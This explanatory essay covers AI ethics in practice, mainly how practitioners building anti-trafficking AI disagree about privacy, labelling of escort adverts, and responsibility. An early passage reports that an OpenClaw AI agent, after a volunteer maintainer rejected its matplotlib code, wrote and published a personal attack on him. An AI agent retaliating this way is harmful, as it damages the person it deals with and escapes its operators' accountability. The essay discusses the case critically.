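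*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. Twenty passages from the interviews, but none of the papers, described practitioners who did not know about existing ethics guidelines, such as those from the ACM and IEEE, or had no contact with them. This is compatible with the rise in awareness that Deng and colleagues report, because people can care about AI ethics without having read a guideline. The figure counts passages rather than people, so it does not show how common the problem is.

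Nguyen and colleagues also argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible because nobody in them can answer for what happened. They apply this idea to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. An OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular programming library. When a volunteer who maintained the library rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent, and the agent itself could not be fined or feel shame.

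Nguyen and colleagues accept that people can change the arrangement, which makes their argument less pessimistic than it sounds. For instance, a code-hosting website could require every agent to have a named operator. Under that rule, the volunteer would have had someone to complain to, although the operator might still have blamed the company that made the model.

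## Committed practitioners who disagree: AI against human trafficking

Commercial pressure explains part of what goes wrong in technology companies, but practitioners with a strong moral purpose also disagree about what that purpose requires of them. People who build AI to fight human trafficking are a useful example, because almost all of them already agree that exploitation is wrong. Trafficking means recruiting, moving or holding people by force, fraud or coercion to exploit them, often for sex or labour. Developers have built software that searches adverts for signs of trafficking, rates companies' suppliers for the risk of forced labour, and helps victims find support.

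Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 of these practitioners for 30 to 90 minutes each between October 2025 and February 2026. Six were professional contacts, the researchers found three through searches, and other interviewees referred five. Three worked in universities, one in a research institute, three in the private or technology sector and three in civil society. Of the other four, one worked for an international organisation, one for a non-profit that supports survivors, one for a partnership that provides technology to anti-trafficking groups, and one in a mix of law enforcement and start-up work.

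Money still mattered to some of them. One, who worked on supply chain software, said "we still need to drive revenue first", and an adviser to civil society groups said that a non-profit's customer is its donor. But money does little to explain the sharpest disagreements, which were about how to help victims.

### Different work, different harms

Do-Ngoc and Carmel sort the interviewees' concerns into four "moral economies", meaning shared ideas about what counts as good or careless work.

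| Kind of work | Harm that stands out | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Victims whom nobody finds | Combine as many records as possible |
| Victim support | Someone dangerous learning what a victim has disclosed | Collect and keep very little |
| Corporate compliance | Legal, financial or reputational damage to a company | Rate suppliers as low, medium or high risk |
| Research and coordination | Data that misrepresent the people they describe | Question the categories, or ask workers directly |

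The non-profit's chatbot gives information to people who may be in danger. Its designers assumed that "somebody might be using it with an abuser looking over their shoulder". The chatbot therefore has a quick-exit button, resets after two hours without activity, and does not use accounts or collect IP addresses. These protections mean it cannot easily help a returning user pick up where they left off.

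A developer of tools for investigating the dark web took almost the opposite approach, combining internet traffic records, advertising data and other sources. "I only care about GDPR as I protect the data that I have," the developer said, adding that where people are being exploited "they have no right to privacy". The chatbot's designers saw digital traces as a way for abusers to find victims, while the developer saw them as a way for investigators to do so. Yet both could sincerely tick a box saying that they protect personal data.

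If compliance work reveals a risk of forced labour at a factory, a company can stop buying from it, which reduces the company's risk but may do nothing for the workers. The civil society adviser doubted that simply avoiding such risks did much against forced labour.

However, a person's job does not determine what they notice. An academic who builds tools for police and border agencies worried about biased training data and surveillance. This interviewee thought a system became far riskier when it moved from finding general patterns to identifying individuals, and accepted that refusing to identify individuals would limit investigations. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that these concerns came from the interviewee's experience of both academia and law enforcement.

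That is plausible, but the study included too few people in each kind of work to separate the effect of a job from that of personality. Cautious people may choose victim support in the first place. The projects also differed. The dark-web developer was talking partly about child trafficking, and might have designed the chatbot much as its team did. A better test would show the same material to people in different roles.

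### Reading the same advertisement

Research on escort adverts comes close to such a test. *Always Lurking* (Hundman, 2017) describes software that scores sets of adverts for their risk of trafficking. The work led to a search system containing over 100 million adverts, which more than 200 law enforcement agencies used. Training such software usually requires examples that people have labelled as trafficking or not, and the labels depend heavily on who assigns them.

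*A Non-Parametric Learning Approach to Identify Online Human Trafficking* (2016) trained a model partly on experts' labels. A police officer and a trafficking survivor labelled the same 150 adverts, according to *Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads* (Lugo-Graulich, 2022). One marked 38 as trafficking and the other 139. They agreed on only 35 adverts (23%), whereas two people who marked 38 and 139 at random would agree on about 29%. A follow-up study used a single police expert, so the disagreement no longer appeared in the data, although it had not been resolved.

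Lugo-Graulich's team tested 27 supposed signs of trafficking on 1,586 adverts from 318 closed cases. For most of the adverts, the team used case files rather than an expert's impression to decide whether trafficking had occurred. Many of the signs that investigators relied on did not predict trafficking.

| Feature of the advert | Why people took it as a sign | Another explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
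| Specifies who travels to whom | A trafficker restricts the victim's movements | The worker wants control over the meeting | No reliable link |
| Screens clients | A trafficker does the screening | The worker wants to stay safe | No reliable link |
| Offers more than one person | A trafficker controls several victims | Workers travel together for safety | No reliable link |
| Uses phrases such as "new in town" | Traffickers move victims often | All kinds of sex workers travel, and novelty attracts clients | Over 70% less likely to be trafficking |

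Four features did predict trafficking: disguising the phone number to evade software, naming the person's ethnicity, assuring clients that the person is trustworthy, and suggesting youth. The last is doubtful because police look for adverts that suggest youth, which makes them more likely to appear in case files. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Unconventional Wisdom* (2024), the police, prosecutors and victim advocates who advised the project were surprised that so many familiar "red flags" did not predict trafficking.

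Some of the disagreement was moral. Several police and prosecutors in the project's focus groups thought nobody would sell sex if they had a choice. Anyone who believes this has reason to label almost every escort advert as trafficking. Sex workers and victim advocates replied that one has to ask whether the person consented. A developer who trains a model on either group's labels takes a side, perhaps without knowing about the disagreement.

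Even a genuine sign of trafficking will flag many people who are not victims. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 adverts involve trafficking, and that a sign appears in 40% of those and 14% of the rest. The odds of trafficking are then about four times higher when the sign is present. The software flags 20 trafficking adverts and 133 others, so 87% of its flags are wrong, and it misses the other 30 trafficking adverts. If the developer requires a second sign, the software will flag fewer sex workers but miss more victims. This choice determines how many people police investigate for each victim they find, though it can look like a routine accuracy setting. Sex workers in the focus groups described living in fear of arrest.

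Signs of labour trafficking can be even less informative. *"Spotting the Signs" of Trafficking Recruitment Online* (2019) examined 430 adverts on a Lithuanian website for people seeking work abroad and found at least one supposed sign in 98.4% of them, so software that flagged every advert with a sign would flag nearly all of them.

### One decision about photographs

Do-Ngoc and Carmel follow ethical concerns through four "moments": perceiving an issue, judging its weight, acting on it, and building the result into a system. A research institute's tool for screening workers for exploitation is an example of a concern that made it through all four.

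1. The team needed to distinguish workers with similar names. Photographs would have helped, but the team saw that they might also put workers at risk.
2. Frontline practitioners supported photographs. The team weighed their value against the possible harm and decided that the risk was too great.
3. The team was able to act on its judgement. A researcher credited the "luxury of time" at the institute for its fieldwork and revisions.
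4. The finished tool collects no photographs. It also restricts access to voice recordings and asks workers whether they want help to leave their situation.

A later version could bring photographs back, since another organisation has taken over responsibility for the tool and the team has adapted it for other countries. The decision to remove them was also debatable. The same researcher said that the team were "not experts" in the field, yet they overruled people who were, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel do not report what workers thought about photographs.

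Other concerns also had little effect in practice. When the interviewers asked an investigator whether demographic data could lead to racial profiling, the investigator replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that investigative work had given this person no way to think about the problem, though the investigator may have been careful because the interview was recorded. The dark-web developer recognised privacy as an issue but gave it little weight compared with finding victims. A researcher studying forced labour at sea wanted to spend time with the people who would use the tool, but the fellowship provided neither the money nor the contacts, and the researcher lost motivation. The academic who worked with border agencies built a model of vulnerability that put more weight on protecting people, but few adopted it.

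These failures need different remedies. The investigator might learn something from people whom police have profiled. An ethics course would not have helped the researcher studying forced labour, who already knew what to do.

### Why "gap" may be the wrong word

Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, object to describing the difficulty of applying guidelines as a gap between principles and practice that better tools should bridge. They argue that this common metaphor separates principles from practices, puts them in a fixed order and assumes that neither changes. In the three start-ups they studied, principles and practices were intertwined and kept changing.

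The argument is persuasive for privacy. The principle "respect privacy" does not settle in advance whether a chatbot should remember a frightened user. Designers work out what privacy requires by deciding such questions, and their decisions affect what they mean by privacy in the next project. Their practice did not fall short of a complete principle, because none existed beforehand. Many of these decisions, such as who labels the adverts, look technical, so a team that checks its system against a list of principles only at the end may never examine the choices that mattered most.

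Putting a principle into practice can also change it for the worse. Moats's *The Narrowing of Values* describes a Finnish start-up that wanted to apply ethical principles. It chose transparency as the principle that would make the others possible, and created a public register of AI systems for Helsinki and Amsterdam. During the work, "transparency" came to mean only that developers report information about their own systems, though it had once also meant opening a company's records and accounts to outside watchdogs. Moats thinks this narrowing can happen without bad intentions, because a project needs the support of interested parties, who then influence what the value means.

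The argument goes too far if it implies that gaps never exist. The researcher with the fellowship knew what responsible work required but could not do it, which is a gap in the ordinary sense. Do-Ngoc and Carmel allow for this, because they reject the idea of a single gap and use their four moments to identify several places where a good intention can fail. Defenders of principles can also accept, as Rawls did, that particular cases may change those principles.

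### How a practitioner can still be wrong

Even if people work out what privacy means as they go, they can still reason badly about it, as the dark-web developer did. An investigator cannot know who is exploiting whom before looking, so a broad search will include people who are neither traffickers nor victims. Those people keep their right to privacy despite somebody else's crime. The developer also read the GDPR too narrowly, because it restricts what data organisations may collect as well as how they protect it. Some mistakes are factual, whatever moral economy a developer works in. For example, a developer might treat "new in town" as evidence of trafficking when the best available data suggested the opposite.

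Moats suggests asking how easily a narrowed version of a value can be reversed and how responsive it is to outsiders' complaints. By this test, leaving out photographs was a fairly safe choice, because the team could add them later but could not recall them after a leak. Dark-web investigations do worse, since people who don't know that their data have been combined cannot complain. The test has limits, because an irreversible choice may still be reasonable. If a chatbot keeps no record of a conversation, nobody can recover it when a victim later needs evidence, but the added safety may justify that loss.

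Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviews cannot show which practitioners helped victims most, because the researchers did not observe anyone at work, measure what the systems did, or interview anyone as a survivor or exploited worker. The interviews also cannot show how common each view is, because they covered only fourteen people, mostly found through contacts and referrals. The study is better evidence that these disagreements exist than of what causes them.

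### Passing responsibility along

Earlier research found a similar pattern among practitioners with no particular moral cause. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 people in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and the private sector. All considered ethics important, but they spread responsibility across the legislators, employers and clients who set the terms of a project, and the users and machines that affected what happened afterwards. One participant felt protected by the employer's ethical motto but could not remember it.

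The participants kept some responsibility because their clients rarely understood the technical work. One said someone is always telling you "what to do, not how to do it". The "how" includes which labels to trust and how many signs to require, so the most consequential decisions may get no outside review. Another participant admitted that practitioners often make trade-offs "naively and in line with our own experiences".

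Two of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees also passed responsibility to others. A software engineer thought ethics was up to whoever applies a tool, and the dark-web developer said that, after several layers of checks, it was up to the courts. A shared moral purpose evidently does not prevent this, although both worked in the private or technology sector, so their reasoning may come more from the sector than from the anti-trafficking cause. The appeal to courts is also weak, because if police question a sex worker over a false flag and then let her go, no judge considers whether the software was right.

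Orr and Davis conclude that such norms rule out any simple way of assigning blame. But people can still be to blame when assigning it is complicated. An engineer who sells an unreliable sign of trafficking as proof and an officer who acts on it without checking can both be at fault. Practitioners' statements also show only how they themselves see responsibility, and they have an obvious interest in who gets blamed.

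### Bringing in the people affected

Do-Ngoc and Carmel want to build "epistemic infrastructure", meaning lasting arrangements that let different people's knowledge influence a system's design. These would include money for long-term work with affected communities, joint reviews of how a project defines its problem and chooses its data, and a way for concerns to change decisions. Teams would also record the options they rejected, because an ordinary audit examines the data a system holds and can easily miss a decision not to collect photographs.

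They did not test the proposal, but some of their interviews support parts of it. For example, the researcher behind the worker-screening tool said that meeting users could quickly change the project's direction. People also need the authority to use what they learn. A researcher at the international organisation could refuse to share victims' data with law enforcement because the unit's job was protection. Another interviewee described tools that ended when staff left.

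Lugo-Graulich's project is the closest thing to outside evidence. It consulted survivors, sex workers and criminal justice professionals before collecting data and again after analysing them. Sex workers said that emojis and terms for payment were ordinary marketing, and neither predicted trafficking in the data. Without the sex workers, the team might have had little reason to doubt the conventional view that these were signs of trafficking. Some sex workers also thought that professional photographs suggested consent, but the data showed no significant link. Only about 143 of the adverts came from cases that the team had classified as not trafficking, so the study could have missed weaker links in either direction.

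None of this shows that consultation led police to find more victims or arrest fewer sex workers. One sex worker warned that the research might give police another tool to use against people like her. Being consulted did not give her a veto. The team reported her objection and recommended caution but still published a guide for investigators, which may have been the right decision.

Affected people also disagree with one another. Sex workers and survivors interpreted restrictions on where to meet clients differently. Survivors had also regarded hidden faces in photographs as suspicious and were surprised when the data did not support this. Developers will learn from consulting both groups, but they will still have to decide what the software should flag.
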